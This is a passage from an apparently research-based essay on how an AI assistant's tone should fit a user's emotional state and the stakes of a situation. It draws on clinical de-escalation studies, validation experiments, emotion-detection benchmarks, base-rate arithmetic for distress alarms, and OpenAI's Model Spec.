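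Clinicians reason that an agitated person may hear a raised voice as a threat and takes in very little, so staff speak in short sentences, allow time for an answer, and repeat themselves as often as necessary. Later guidance is similar. The *Protocol for the management of psychiatric patients with psychomotor agitation* recommends a gentle, relaxed and assured tone combined with firmness, and the review *Verbal de-escalation techniques for the prevention and management of workplace violence* recommends calm, firm and measured speech even when emotions are intense.

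The rule about agreeing is the most useful for a written reply. Richmond and colleagues describe three honest ways to do it, and each can be applied to the patient with the scan:

- Agree with the facts: "Yes, they've moved it twice."
- Agree in principle: "People should get their results promptly."
- Agree with the odds: "Other patients would probably be upset by this too."

None of these accepts that anyone is hiding the result. If no honest agreement is available, Richmond and colleagues advise agreeing to disagree.

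The evidence for these practices is weaker than their wide adoption suggests. *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation* reports that two guideline groups gave verbal de-escalation a grade D recommendation, which rests more on expert opinion than on trials. *Reducing physical assaults on residents through implementation of project BETA* describes a busy emergency department that introduced Project BETA training and surveyed its trainee doctors about assaults by patients. Twelve months later, the annual assault rate had fallen to 11.3 percent, but after the in-person training lapsed, it rose to slightly above its starting level. This pattern is consistent with the training having worked while it lasted, but the COVID-19 pandemic fell in between, and tone was only one of the things the doctors had learned.

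Hospitals have good reasons to try talking to patients before restraining them. *Managing Agitation Associated with Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder in the Emergency Setting* describes a study of more than 1,000 adults in which restrained patients stayed in the emergency department 4.2 hours longer than unrestrained patients. Some of that difference is probably because staff restrain the sickest patients, but restraint also injures people and damages their trust in doctors.

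### Tone as evidence of how serious things are

Another reason for clinicians to watch their tone is that it can affect how patients understand and remember results. In *The effect of varied physician affect on recall, anxiety, and perceptions*, Shapiro, Boggs and colleagues (1992) showed 40 women at risk of breast cancer one of two videos of an oncologist presenting mammogram results. The oncologist and the results were the same in both, but in one the oncologist seemed worried. The women who saw that version judged the situation to be more severe, felt more anxious, had faster pulses and remembered less of what the oncologist had told them.

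The difference in perceived severity is striking because the results gave no grounds for it. The women apparently treated the doctor's manner as information, which was sensible, since the situation was ambiguous and an oncologist knows more about mammograms than most patients.

A doctor's tone can be a strong cue, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have a serious result, and a doctor sounds worried with 80 of those 100 and with 180 of the other 900. Of the 260 patients who hear worry, 80 have a serious result. A patient who hears worry should therefore raise their estimate of the danger from 10 percent to about 31 percent, while one who hears calm should lower it to about 3 percent.

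Now suppose the doctor sounds worried whenever the patient does. If patients' fear is unrelated to their results, the doctor's tone is also unrelated to them, and the right estimate stays at 10 percent. But patients don't know that the doctor is mirroring them, so they take the worried tone as an expert's judgment of their results and raise their estimate to 31 percent.

Unlike the feedback loop of rising arousal, this problem can happen in a single exchange and can affect calm people too. A patient who mentions a dangerous symptom in passing and gets an equally casual answer may conclude that the symptom is harmless.

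Shapiro and colleagues compared only a worried manner and a calm one, so they could not tell whether worry raised the women's estimates or calm lowered them. The sample was also small, at forty people, and the women were watching someone else's consultation. Anxiety may have lowered their recall by interfering with memory, or they may have been studying the doctor's face instead of listening.

### Adding compassion to bad news

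If a worried manner makes people anxious and forgetful, a compassionate one might calm them and help them remember. Researchers have mostly tested this with "analogue patients," people who watch a filmed consultation and imagine themselves as the patient. Fogarty, Curbow and colleagues (1999), in *Can 40 seconds of compassion reduce patient anxiety?*, recruited 123 breast cancer survivors and 87 women who had never had cancer. All watched a doctor explain two chemotherapy options for cancer that had spread. Half saw a version with two short extra segments, in which the doctor acknowledged the patient's worries, promised support, said how hard the decision was and touched her hand.

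Both films made viewers anxious, but the compassionate one less so. According to the summary *Less than a minute of physician compassion can reduce anxiety in women*, average anxiety afterwards was 40 for viewers of the compassionate film and 45 for the other group, on a scale from 20 to 80. The doctor's compassion scores were 220 and 137, respectively. The extra segments therefore greatly improved opinions of the doctor but only modestly reduced viewers' anxiety. Viewers also thought the compassionate doctor was more likely to want the best for the patient, though their choice of treatment didn't change. Recall was fairly poor in both groups.

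Dutch researchers later got a better result for memory. In *The power of clinicians' affective communication* (Sep, van Osch and colleagues, 2014), 50 healthy women watched a consultation about incurable cancer, with or without a few supportive remarks. The diagnosis raised everyone's skin conductance, which then fell further in the women who heard the remarks. Those women also remembered more. A companion paper, *Reducing patients’ anxiety and uncertainty, and improving recall in bad news consultations* (van Osch, Sep and colleagues, 2014), also reported less anxiety and uncertainty. The gain in memory was only just significant (p = 0.05) and was clearest for the prognosis. The remarks took 38 seconds, according to *During bad news consultation, patients remember more when doctor is empathic*, an account by NIVEL, the institute that ran the study.

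Nardelli, Greco and colleagues (2018), an Italian team, tried a similar design in *Affective communication during bad news consultation*. They added four supportive comments and measured heart rate variability, which reflects the balance between the stress response and the body's calming system. Visser, Tollenaar and colleagues (2019) used a larger sample in *Does silence speak louder than words?* and compared ordinary communication with supportive speech and with attentive silence.

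| Experiment | Viewers analyzed | Change to the consultation | Stress | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogarty and colleagues | 210 women | Two short supportive segments | Less anxiety | Fairly poor in both groups |
| Sep and colleagues, van Osch and colleagues | 50 women | 38 seconds of supportive remarks | Less anxiety, bigger fall in skin conductance | Better |
| Nardelli and colleagues | 54 women | Four supportive comments | Signs of less stress | No difference |
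| Visser and colleagues | 217 people | Supportive speech or attentive silence | Did not explain the gain in memory | Better recognition, same free recall |

The benefit for anxiety looks fairly solid, and it fits evidence from real cancer consultations. In *An examination of the initial cancer consultation of medical and radiation oncologists*, patients of warmer doctors were less anxious both straight afterwards and a week later. That result is only a correlation, and less anxious patients may bring out more warmth in a doctor. According to the review *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, the signs of stress in the Italian study are also ambiguous, because the standard film was associated with more activity in both the stress response and the calming system.

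The evidence that support improves memory is weaker, and the effect is harder to explain. *The value of physicians' affect-oriented communication for patients' recall of information* (Visser, Tollenaar and colleagues, 2017) reviewed six video experiments and found mostly positive effects on recall, but little evidence that support worked by lowering stress. *How oncologists' communication improves (analogue) patients' recall of information* (Medendorp, Visser and colleagues, 2017) found that when a doctor conveyed trustworthiness, viewers remembered more and had a smaller heart rate response, but the change in heart rate didn't account for the better recall. Viewers may pay closer attention to a doctor they like. In the real consultations, patients remembered more after shorter appointments, which is a reason not to add much more than 40 seconds of support.

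These experiments also changed more than tone. One of the Dutch remarks, "No matter what happens, we won't ever abandon you," is a promise that could comfort a patient with incurable cancer in any tone. Shapiro and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of tone, because they changed the doctor's manner and kept the results the same.

### Validating and invalidating replies

Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti tested validation more directly in 2011. They gave 70 students a stressful mental arithmetic task, asked how they felt, and replied with either validating or invalidating comments. Later accounts of the results differ. *Evaluating the Effect of Interpersonal Responding on Emotional Sensitivity and Reactivity* (Erikson, 2011), a dissertation that Fruzzetti supervised, says that validation reliably lowered both self-reported and physiological arousal. *The who and what of validation*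 (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that validated students' heart rates fell, but their negative feelings didn't change significantly and their skin conductance rose. Invalidated students got worse on all three measures, with a steeper rise in skin conductance.

With only two groups, the experiment couldn't show whether validation had helped or invalidation had hurt, so Greville-Harris and colleagues added a third group who got no reply. Ninety volunteers did three rounds of arithmetic that nobody could finish in time. After each round, the experimenter told some that lots of people had felt the same way and others that they shouldn't be so stressed. The third group typed their feelings into an online form.

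Volunteers who received invalidating comments felt less safe, and their heart rates rose relative to both other groups. They also made up eight of the ten volunteers who said they wouldn't take part again. Validated volunteers did no better than those who had filled in the form, and their skin conductance was higher, perhaps because talking to a stranger is more arousing than typing. The volunteers were healthy young adults annoyed by arithmetic, so validation may do more for someone in real trouble. On this evidence, though, avoiding a dismissive reply matters more than finding an especially validating one.

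A reply can be kindly meant and still dismissive. Erikson counts "fragilizing", or warm, well-meant support for behavior that doesn't serve the person, as a form of invalidation. Greville-Harris and colleagues note that when doctors reassure patients that nothing is wrong, some patients feel that nobody has taken them seriously. "I'm sure the scan is fine" would be risky because it brushes the fear aside and the speaker can't know that it's true.

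Anger looks like the hardest emotion to validate safely. Kuo and colleagues suspected that validating it would make it worse, because angry people already feel certain and want to act, but too few of their participants were mainly angry to test this. Ohio State University's *The power of validation in helping people stay positive* (2020) describes three experiments in which 307 students recounted something that had made them furious. Students recovered their positive mood when the listener validated their anger, but not when the listener questioned it. Negative emotion did not differ significantly between the groups, so validation did not appear to worsen or reduce the anger. One of the validating lines, "Of course you'd be angry about that," also comes close to endorsement.

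### Comfort against reframing

Validation doesn't try to change how the person sees events. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested what happens when the listener does try. They showed 89 people a nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps. Each person then talked about it for five to ten minutes with someone close to them, usually a friend, whom the researchers had secretly told to be either warm or detached. In each group, half the listeners were also told to offer a more hopeful view of the film, including facts such as the later closure of the cattle markets it showed, and half were told to give no opinion.

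| | With warmth | Without warmth | With reframing | Without reframing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upset after the talk (1–10) | 7.01 | 6.23 | 6.17 | 7.10 |
| Upset two days later, after seeing the film again | No significant effect | No significant effect | 5.70 | 7.08 |

Warmth left people more upset straight after the conversation, while reframing left them less upset, even two days later. But people with a warm listener felt closer to that person and less lonely, though both effects had faded by the second session. They also tended to rate the conversation as more helpful. A reply can therefore feel better but do less to relieve distress, which is a problem for anyone who relies on users' ratings.

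Warmth and reframing didn't interfere with each other, so a listener could offer both. Listeners who reframed, even the detached ones, were also instructed to first insist that the person's emotions were normal and legitimate. The detached listeners validated in words but kept a cool manner. The study can't show what reframing would have done without that first validation.

The researchers relied on listeners' reports that they had followed the script. The distress also came from a film about other people's suffering, which is easier to reframe than one's own diagnosis. But an earlier experiment by Lepore and colleagues supports the same conclusion. After watching an upsetting film, people talked to a supportive listener, talked to a challenging one, talked alone or didn't talk. When they saw the film again, only those who had talked to the challenging listener had recovered better than those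 who hadn't talked.

For the patient with the scan, a reframing reply might be, "You're really scared, and that makes sense. Clinics move appointments for all sorts of reasons, so the delay doesn't tell you what they found." This reply works only if its second sentence is true.

### Where the rules conflict

Some of the disagreements are small. Motivational interviewing recommends replies slightly less intense than what the client expressed. Carkhuff's raters mark a reply down only if it leaves out a noticeable part of what the client expressed, so few of them would object to "You're worried" said to a scared person. Motivational interviewing also warns against exaggerating a feeling, because the client may argue that the reply overstates it. Parents do exaggerate when they mirror a baby's feelings, but they don't face that risk because babies can't argue.

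Calm is harder to reconcile with candor about danger. De-escalation requires a relaxed voice, but the mammogram experiment suggests that listeners take a relaxed voice as a sign that little is wrong. A doctor who reports a tumor in that voice may mislead the patient even if every word is correct. The practical answer is to state the seriousness in words, for example "This is serious, and here is what we do today," and keep the voice steady. None of these experiments compared that combination with a worried voice, so the advice is an inference from several findings.

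Timing is also difficult because, according to Rimé's theory, people who have just had a shock want comfort and aren't ready to see things differently, even though reframing is what helps them recover. People also tend to resent advice that comes before any acknowledgment of how they feel. The usual compromise is to acknowledge first and reframe second, and Nils and Rimé's instructions to listeners followed that order.

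How much emotional attention people want also depends on the problem. The review *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* found that viewers generally preferred doctors who focused on the patient's perspective, but not when the problem was acute and physical.

### Replies without a face or voice

In nearly all this evidence, the speaker can see or hear the listener. A nurse can name a strong feeling while showing only a mild one, because words and voice are separate channels. An assistant that replies in text has only the words, with their punctuation, length and order. It can still name a strong feeling without showing one, by writing "You're really scared" rather than "Oh no, that's terrifying!!", but the reader has to imagine the steady voice, and a frightened reader may imagine a bored one instead.

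Other tools are unavailable to an assistant. It can't touch a person's hand, and it can't use the attentive silence that helped viewers in the 2019 experiment, because a pause on a screen looks like a slow connection. It can't truthfully say "I felt exactly the same way when I did the task," which was one of Greville-Harris's validating lines. It also shouldn't promise never to abandon someone, since its developer may retire it.

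Text has some advantages over speech. In the recall experiments, people watched a consultation once and were tested on what they remembered, whereas a user can scroll up and reread the dose. A written reply also can't convey alarm through a trembling voice.

Kuo and colleagues ran the experiment closest to how a text assistant works. They had 126 students listen to a story in which they were rejected, then rate twelve emotions. A computer picked the strongest emotion and displayed a line for ten seconds saying that 90 percent or 10 percent of other people had reported similarly. Among students who generally had more trouble managing their emotions, the 90 percent line raised positive feeling more than the 10 percent line did if the emotion was shame or sadness, and less if it was fear. A frightened person may get little from learning that most other people are frightened too. The researchers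 had fixed the percentages in advance, so an assistant that copied the method would be comforting people with made-up statistics.

It is also unclear whether people read a chatbot's tone as evidence, as the women did with the oncologist's. They might discount it because they know the system has seen no scan, or trust it because the system sounds well informed about everything else. Until someone tests this, it is safer to state the stakes outright than to rely on tone to convey them. If the patient adds that both legs have felt weak since Tuesday, the assistant should tell them to go to an emergency department now, and explain why, in the same even tone it used about the appointment.

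## Reading the user's state and the stakes

An assistant can tell the patient with weak legs to go to the emergency department only if it notices that the weakness matters more than the rescheduled appointments. Before choosing a tone, it needs to estimate how the user feels and how much harm could follow. It can judge feelings mostly from the user's wording, but it must judge harm from the facts of the case, which the user may mention in passing or leave out.

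### Reading emotion from text

The simplest method is a word list. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, describes one with scores for the valence and arousal of about 55,000 English words and phrases. For each new entry he sought nine raters, who chose a number from −3 to 3, and he averaged their answers and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. A program can then score a whole message, as researchers did with American and Chinese social media posts in *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024):

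message valence = sum of (each word's valence × times it appears) / number of words in the message

Mohammad's raters agreed closely. When he split them randomly into two groups, the groups' arousal scores correlated at 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they rated words in isolation, so "die" gets the same score in "my father is going to die" as in "I'd die for a coffee." Averaging scores across a message also dilutes strong words. If one word scores −0.9 and the others score zero, a ten-word message averages −0.09 and a thirty-word message −0.03, so a user who explains a crisis at length appears less unhappy than one who describes it briefly.

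A trained classifier takes account of whole sentences. To build one, developers collect texts already rated for emotion, use a small language model such as BERT to turn each text into a row of numbers, and fit a formula that predicts the rating from the numbers. They can skip this training by asking a large language model how the writer feels, perhaps after showing it some examples.

Two studies compared estimates from these methods with the writers' own ratings of their feelings. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a competition that used essays and lists of feeling words written by US service workers. In *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 young adults told a conversational agent about everyday events in 1,093 sessions over two weeks. The table gives the correlations with the self-ratings.

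| Method | Texts | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Everyday events | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Formula fitted to BERT's output | Essays and feeling words | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 with examples | Essays and feeling words | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with guided reasoning | Everyday events | 0.68 | 0.24 |

Going by the squared correlations, Claude's reading accounted for 46 percent of the variation in how pleasant people felt but under 6 percent of the variation in how agitated they were (arousal). GPT-5's better figure for arousal came largely from users whose earlier texts and ratings it had seen. The people whose texts GPT-5 read were also answering the question "How are you feeling?", which few people do when they ask an assistant about a tax form.

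*Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Tee, 2026) combined methods by adding word-list scores to a trained model, and reached an average correlation of 0.547 in the same competition.

When the systems misjudged arousal, they often overestimated it. Eight of Quan's 19 participants said the agent misjudged intensity. One found its reading of her emotions "way too extreme," and another distinguished venting from actually being angry. Hryhoryeva and colleagues noticed that their models tended to give strong ratings, so they told the models to pick the weakest rating the text would support. Developers of AI assistants could easily use the same instruction.

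After Quan's agent had given its advice, Claude made the opposite error and estimated users' arousal about 1.1 points too low on a nine-point scale. A developer who relied on those estimates would overestimate how much the agent calmed people.

Some of this difficulty comes from the text itself, because people don't always write the way they feel, and even a better model won't detect agitation that doesn't show in the text. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a study of Canadian parliamentary speeches in which one group of coders read transcripts and another watched video. The groups judged sentiment similarly, but their arousal ratings essentially measured different things.

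### What speech adds

Agitated people tend to speak faster and louder, at a higher and more variable pitch, while people low in arousal sound lower, flatter and slower, according to *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (2026). These cues provide much of the emotional information that text lacks. In *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability*, Lahtinen, Mustanoja and Räsänen (2026) predicted how aroused speakers sounded to listeners. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the listeners, predictions from sound alone scored 0.69 and predictions from words alone scored 0.20. For valence, or how positive or negative the speakers sounded, words scored 0.27 and sound 0.21. The best combination scored 0.43, though it also used the listeners' arousal ratings.

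Loudness alone can be enough to tell emotions apart when actors perform them. In one set of recordings analyzed in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026), angry speech was about 14 decibels louder than sad speech, and a program could separate the two almost perfectly. The differences in loudness were smaller in a second set.

Small gaps are a problem because loudness also varies for other reasons, such as how far someone is from the microphone. Suppose recordings of each emotion vary with a standard deviation of 5 decibels, and a program picks the emotion whose average loudness is closer to the recording's. It will be right about 92 percent of the time if the averages are 14 decibels apart, but only about 58 percent of the time if they are 2 decibels apart, which might be the difference between mildly annoyed and mildly tired.

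People struggle with weak cues as well. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026), listeners heard a synthetic voice speak a line whose words gave no clue to the emotion, and chose which of two replies suited the tone. Seven independent listeners were right between 54 and 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Listeners scored around 90 percent in longer conversations, where they could hear a user become frustrated after a particular failure.

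Models that take in audio directly do worse than these figures might suggest. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *VocalGrad*, altered recordings so that the pitch, speed, volume or another quality rose or fell, then asked people and five models which change they heard. People were right 94 percent of the time, and the best model was right 52 percent of the time.

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested seven audio models on recordings of people who had put a hand in near-freezing or warm water. When the speakers read out neutral sentences, the models did no better than chance at telling who was in pain. When the speakers stated their pain rating aloud, the same models scored between 87.5 and 99.7 percent. For one model, gpt-realtime, adding sound produced more false alarms without improving detection. It reported pain in 85 percent of the neutral clips from people who weren't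 in pain, compared with 6 percent when it had only the transcript.

The recordings did contain some information, since an ordinary statistical classifier working from 88 acoustic measurements reached 66 percent. Giving the models such measurements as text improved some comparisons between two clips by up to 32 points. For now, a voice assistant may do better with a separate program that measures the voice and passes it the numbers.

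Voice assistants can also take emotional cues from sources other than speech. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that accepts an estimate of the user's valence and arousal from a camera, a body sensor or the user's own description. When users' speech was openly emotional, an existing model, Qwen3-Omni, scored almost as well for empathy as Sympatheia, 4.69 against 4.74 out of 5. When the speech was neutral and the system supplied the emotion separately, Qwen3-Omni scored 2.59 and Sympatheia scored 4.37.

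In another test, a written description of the user's emotion raised Sympatheia's score on neutral speech from 1.63 to 3.57. The researchers had paired emotions with neutral questions at random, so nobody could have guessed the right one from the voice. The result shows that the assistant can use a stated emotion, but gives little evidence of how well it detects one. The judge, Qwen3-Omni, also came from the model family that generated the training data.

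### Estimating the stakes from the facts

Even a perfect reading of emotion would leave the stakes open. Consider two invented messages:

- "Quick one before my next call: my chest has been a bit tight since lunch and my left arm feels heavy. Which antacid works fastest?"
- "I WANT TO DIE. I just emailed the whole department about our new 'pubic relations' strategy!!! What do I DO"

| | Chest tightness | Typo |
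|---|---|---|
| Arousal in the wording | Low | High |
| Valence in the wording | Close to neutral | Very unpleasant |
| Worst plausible outcome | Death from a heart attack | A week of jokes |
| Time to act | Minutes | Any time today |
| Useful reply | Call emergency services now, and why | A one-line correction to send |

To estimate the stakes, an assistant can list the facts, then ask what could go wrong, how likely that is, how soon it could happen and whether anyone could undo it. It shouldn't judge the stakes by the most likely explanation alone. Indigestion may be a more likely cause of a tight chest than a heart attack, but missing a heart attack is so much more harmful that even a modest chance of one makes the case urgent.

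An assistant can keep its estimates of the user's state and the stakes separate by rewriting the message without its tone before judging the stakes. "Tight chest since lunch, heavy left arm" still looks dangerous, while "an email contained an embarrassing typo" doesn't. The pain experiment offers some support for relying on stated facts, since the models did well once speakers put their pain into words. However, repeating a stated rating is much easier than medical triage.

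The one serious exception to the rewriting is "I want to die," which may be part of the tone or the most important fact in the message. If the user is suicidal, deleting the phrase would hide that. Here the typo explains the phrase, but it would not if the user had spent the previous hour describing months of hopelessness.

Classifiers have trouble distinguishing suicidal ideation from general distress. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tested several on messages of different severity, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding cases and avoiding false alarms. Suicidal ideation was the hardest category, with scores of 0.15 to 0.32, partly because passive thoughts of death overlap with general distress and partly because there were only 54 examples. Standard moderation tools did best on suicide attempts, at about 0.71 to 0.73, but applied that label too often.

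Recognizing distress doesn't guarantee a useful reply either. *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 crisis conversations written by clinicians and counselors, found a gap of 35.3 percent between recognizing distress and acting on it. The strongest model failed to direct the user to a suitable resource in 15.9 percent of the conversations where it had recognized the problem. Most conversations in the gap still included some route to help.

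### Why most alarms are false

The earlier example of unwanted soothing assumed distress in 1 percent of conversations. Suppose instead that 2 percent of messages come from people in acute distress, and that the detector is just as accurate, with 90 percent sensitivity (the share of distressed people it catches) and 95 percent specificity (the share of everyone else it correctly passes over). Out of 10,000 messages:

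| | In acute distress | Not in acute distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

About 27 percent of the detector's alarms (180 of 670) are correct, so an assistant that opened with soothing words after every alarm would still mostly be addressing people who didn't need them.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs several of the researchers. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicide or self-harm content in six. An LLM judge had flagged all six, plus five others. Its specificity was 99.2 percent, but only six of its 11 flags were correct. Because there were only six real cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54 percent.

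Distress is rarer still in messages to a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms from the detector in the table would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 2,200 ordinary messages.

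A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another detector with the same accuracy examines the 670 flagged messages, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it will keep 162 real cases and about 25 false ones. About 87 percent of the remaining alarms are then correct, but the number of missed people rises from 20 to 38. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since an idiom that causes an error in one detector may well cause the same error in the other.

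Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI was starting to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which the company said applied safety guidelines more consistently. This gives the conversation closer attention, but the model can still answer the question normally if the user seems fine.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

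An assistant should act on an alarm when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm of ignoring it, exceeds the chance that it is false, multiplied by the harm of acting needlessly. If 27 percent of alarms are real, acting is worthwhile when ignoring a real alarm is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as acting on a false one. When a life may be at risk, the ratio is far higher, so it would be wrong to ignore alarms just because most are false.

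The harm of a false alarm depends on what the assistant does. Calling the police to someone's home is a drastic response to a joke, while adding one short question to a full answer takes the user only a few seconds. A developer can therefore set a low threshold for running a second check or asking a question, and a much higher one for changing the tone of the whole reply. Telling the user to "take a breath" is a poor response because it annoys people who are calm and does little for someone in danger.

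False alarms can also cause misses later. The participant in Quan's study who found the agent too extreme began softening her wording to compensate. If users learn to hide strong feelings to avoid a lecture, the detector has less evidence of distress when something is really wrong.

Developers usually face more pressure over missed cases than over false alarms. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that when its systems failed to block content they should have, the classifier had usually underestimated the severity, and that the company was adjusting its thresholds. Lowering a threshold catches more real cases but produces more false alarms, unless the detector improves.

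### Earlier messages and personal baselines

Earlier messages can help the detector interpret later ones. One Ash user had devised a code of shapes and symbols for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, with colors for the level of risk. Black meant thinking about it intensely, and red meant being about to act. When the user later sent only the symbols and colors, the safety classifier didn't respond because the messages didn't mention harm in words, though anyone who had read the user's earlier explanation of the code would have understood them.

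OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries," short factual notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. On deliberately difficult tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported 39 percent better performance in suicide and self-harm cases that developed over several conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so it's unclear how many failures remain. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

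The assistant can also use a user's history as a baseline, since a person who always types in capitals isn't shouting. The evidence that this helps with text is mixed. In Hryhoryeva's development tests, examples from the same writer worked only slightly better than examples from strangers, but in the final test GPT-5 estimated arousal much better for writers it had already seen.

Judging emotion from speech seems to require a baseline for comparison. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) attributes 68 percent of the variation in peak pitch to differences between languages and between men and women, so a high voice may reflect the speaker's language or sex more than their emotion. The same study found that Chinese speakers varied their loudness more when angry than English speakers did, so a system tuned to one group could misjudge the other.

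Word lists also carry cultural assumptions. About 95 percent of Mohammad's raters for the new entries lived in the United States. Mohammad (2018), *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, reports that demographic groups differed significantly in how they rated the same words.

Other languages often have poorer lists than English. *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) used 44,728 terms for English and 5,512 for Chinese. Its French list had two million, but native speakers hadn't rated all of them, and the arousal scores were so close together that they barely distinguished calm words from frantic ones. Translating the English list and keeping its scores avoids the shortage, but assumes that both cultures would rate the words the same way.

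### Asking instead of inferring

Long before language models, designers had to choose between asking users how they felt and inferring it. In *Practical Approaches to Comforting Users with Relational Agents*, Bickmore and Schulman (2007) made 16 people anxious with rigged arithmetic tests. An animated character called Louise then asked how they felt. In one condition, people chose from six answers, such as "stressed" and "great," and Louise gave a fitting reply. In the other, they could say whatever they liked, but she always answered, "Really? That is interesting to hear."

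Six of the eight measures favored the menu, and the researchers reported two as significant: people's positive mood held up better, and they were more satisfied with Louise. Negative mood rose equally in both conditions. The difference in satisfaction is significant only on a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the difference in advance, and the free-speech condition gave users a reply that would irritate almost anyone. So the experiment is better evidence that accurate replies matter than that people like menus. A language model can let users speak freely and still reply fittingly, so it avoids the dilemma Bickmore and Schulman faced.

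Asking still makes sense for arousal, because models estimate it poorly from text. Fourteen of Quan's 19 participants valued the agent's clarifying and follow-up questions, though one found they weren't on "the right track." How well people felt understood had little to do with the accuracy of the agent's numerical estimates. An assistant that makes a rough guess and lets the user correct it may therefore seem more understanding than one that guesses precisely and moves on.

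Asking "How are you feeling about that?" presumes less than saying "take a breath," but it is still tiresome after a request to convert a file. A question is worth asking when more than one answer is plausible and the answers call for different replies. That is true of the signed divorce papers but not of the typo. If "I want to die" is still ambiguous in light of the earlier messages, the assistant should ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, since guessing wrong could be disastrous.

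When the danger is immediate, advice should come before any question. The user with the tight chest needs to hear "call emergency services now" in the first sentence, and the assistant can ask afterwards whether anyone is with them.

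## Writing down what tone an assistant should take

Once an assistant has estimated the user's state and the stakes, it needs a rule for choosing a tone based on them. OpenAI has published such rules, mostly as short principles with sample replies. Writing possible rules as formulas is cruder, but makes it easier to see where each one goes wrong.

### OpenAI's published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend" unless the user or the situation calls for something else. It also wants warmth, which it describes as "frank, genuine friendliness, rather than veering saccharine or lapsing into therapy speak." The assistant should avoid sugar-coating, apologize no more than once per context, and keep unrequested observations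 about the user to itself. For example, it shouldn't mention a television it hears while helping with algebra.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. The entries mostly concern teenagers, false premises and what models can do, and neither mentions a new tone rule for adults. The default style may have become less warm before those revisions, since an earlier summary, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), described it as "warm, empathetic, and helpful."

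OpenAI's sample replies are more informative than its principles. If a user types "yooooooooo," the assistant should answer "Yo! What's up?" with a grinning emoji, but OpenAI marks the same answer to a plain "Hello" as a violation. If a user announces with a row of exclamation marks that they are going to be a lawyer, the assistant should reply "Yessss congrats!" and not ask whether they feel ready for the work.

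OpenAI prefers less intensity when the feeling is unpleasant. For a user dreading Monday on Sunday night, it recommends a line of sympathy and a suggestion such as a good coffee. It rejects a version with hype songs and an "epic breakfast" as hyperbolic. The examples suggest that an assistant should match the intensity of good feelings and not exceed that of bad ones, though the principles leave this rule implicit.

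They also separate validating a user's feelings from endorsing the user's beliefs. One user's father died last year, and the user thinks their friends are tired of hearing about it. The approved reply says this can be isolating "when it seems like others expect you to 'move on'," and by using "seems" the assistant avoids confirming what the friends think. The rejected reply says that the friends probably are tired of it. Similarly, the assistant should tell a teenager grounded for being 15 minutes late that the punishment feels harsh, but not that their parents are ridiculous.

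Each rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. OpenAI puts warmth and professionalism at the lowest level, "guideline," so a user can change them just by writing casually. Truthfulness is one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can change it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults like truthfulness "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes." An assistant may therefore adjust its tone in response to a frantic message, but not its claims. If warmth and honesty conflict, the assistant should be polite without telling white lies that amount to sycophancy.

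OpenAI still leaves much to the model's judgment. It asks for "what the moment calls for" and, in speech, "an appropriate level of engagement," without defining either. Most of the style examples involve mild feelings and one or two messages, so they offer little help with someone who is still shouting after five messages. The voice rules can also conflict. Replies should be "contextually emotive," but the assistant should not change how it speaks during a conversation unless the user asks. OpenAI wrote the second rule about accents, but a literal reading would stop a voice assistant from slowing down as a caller became frightened.

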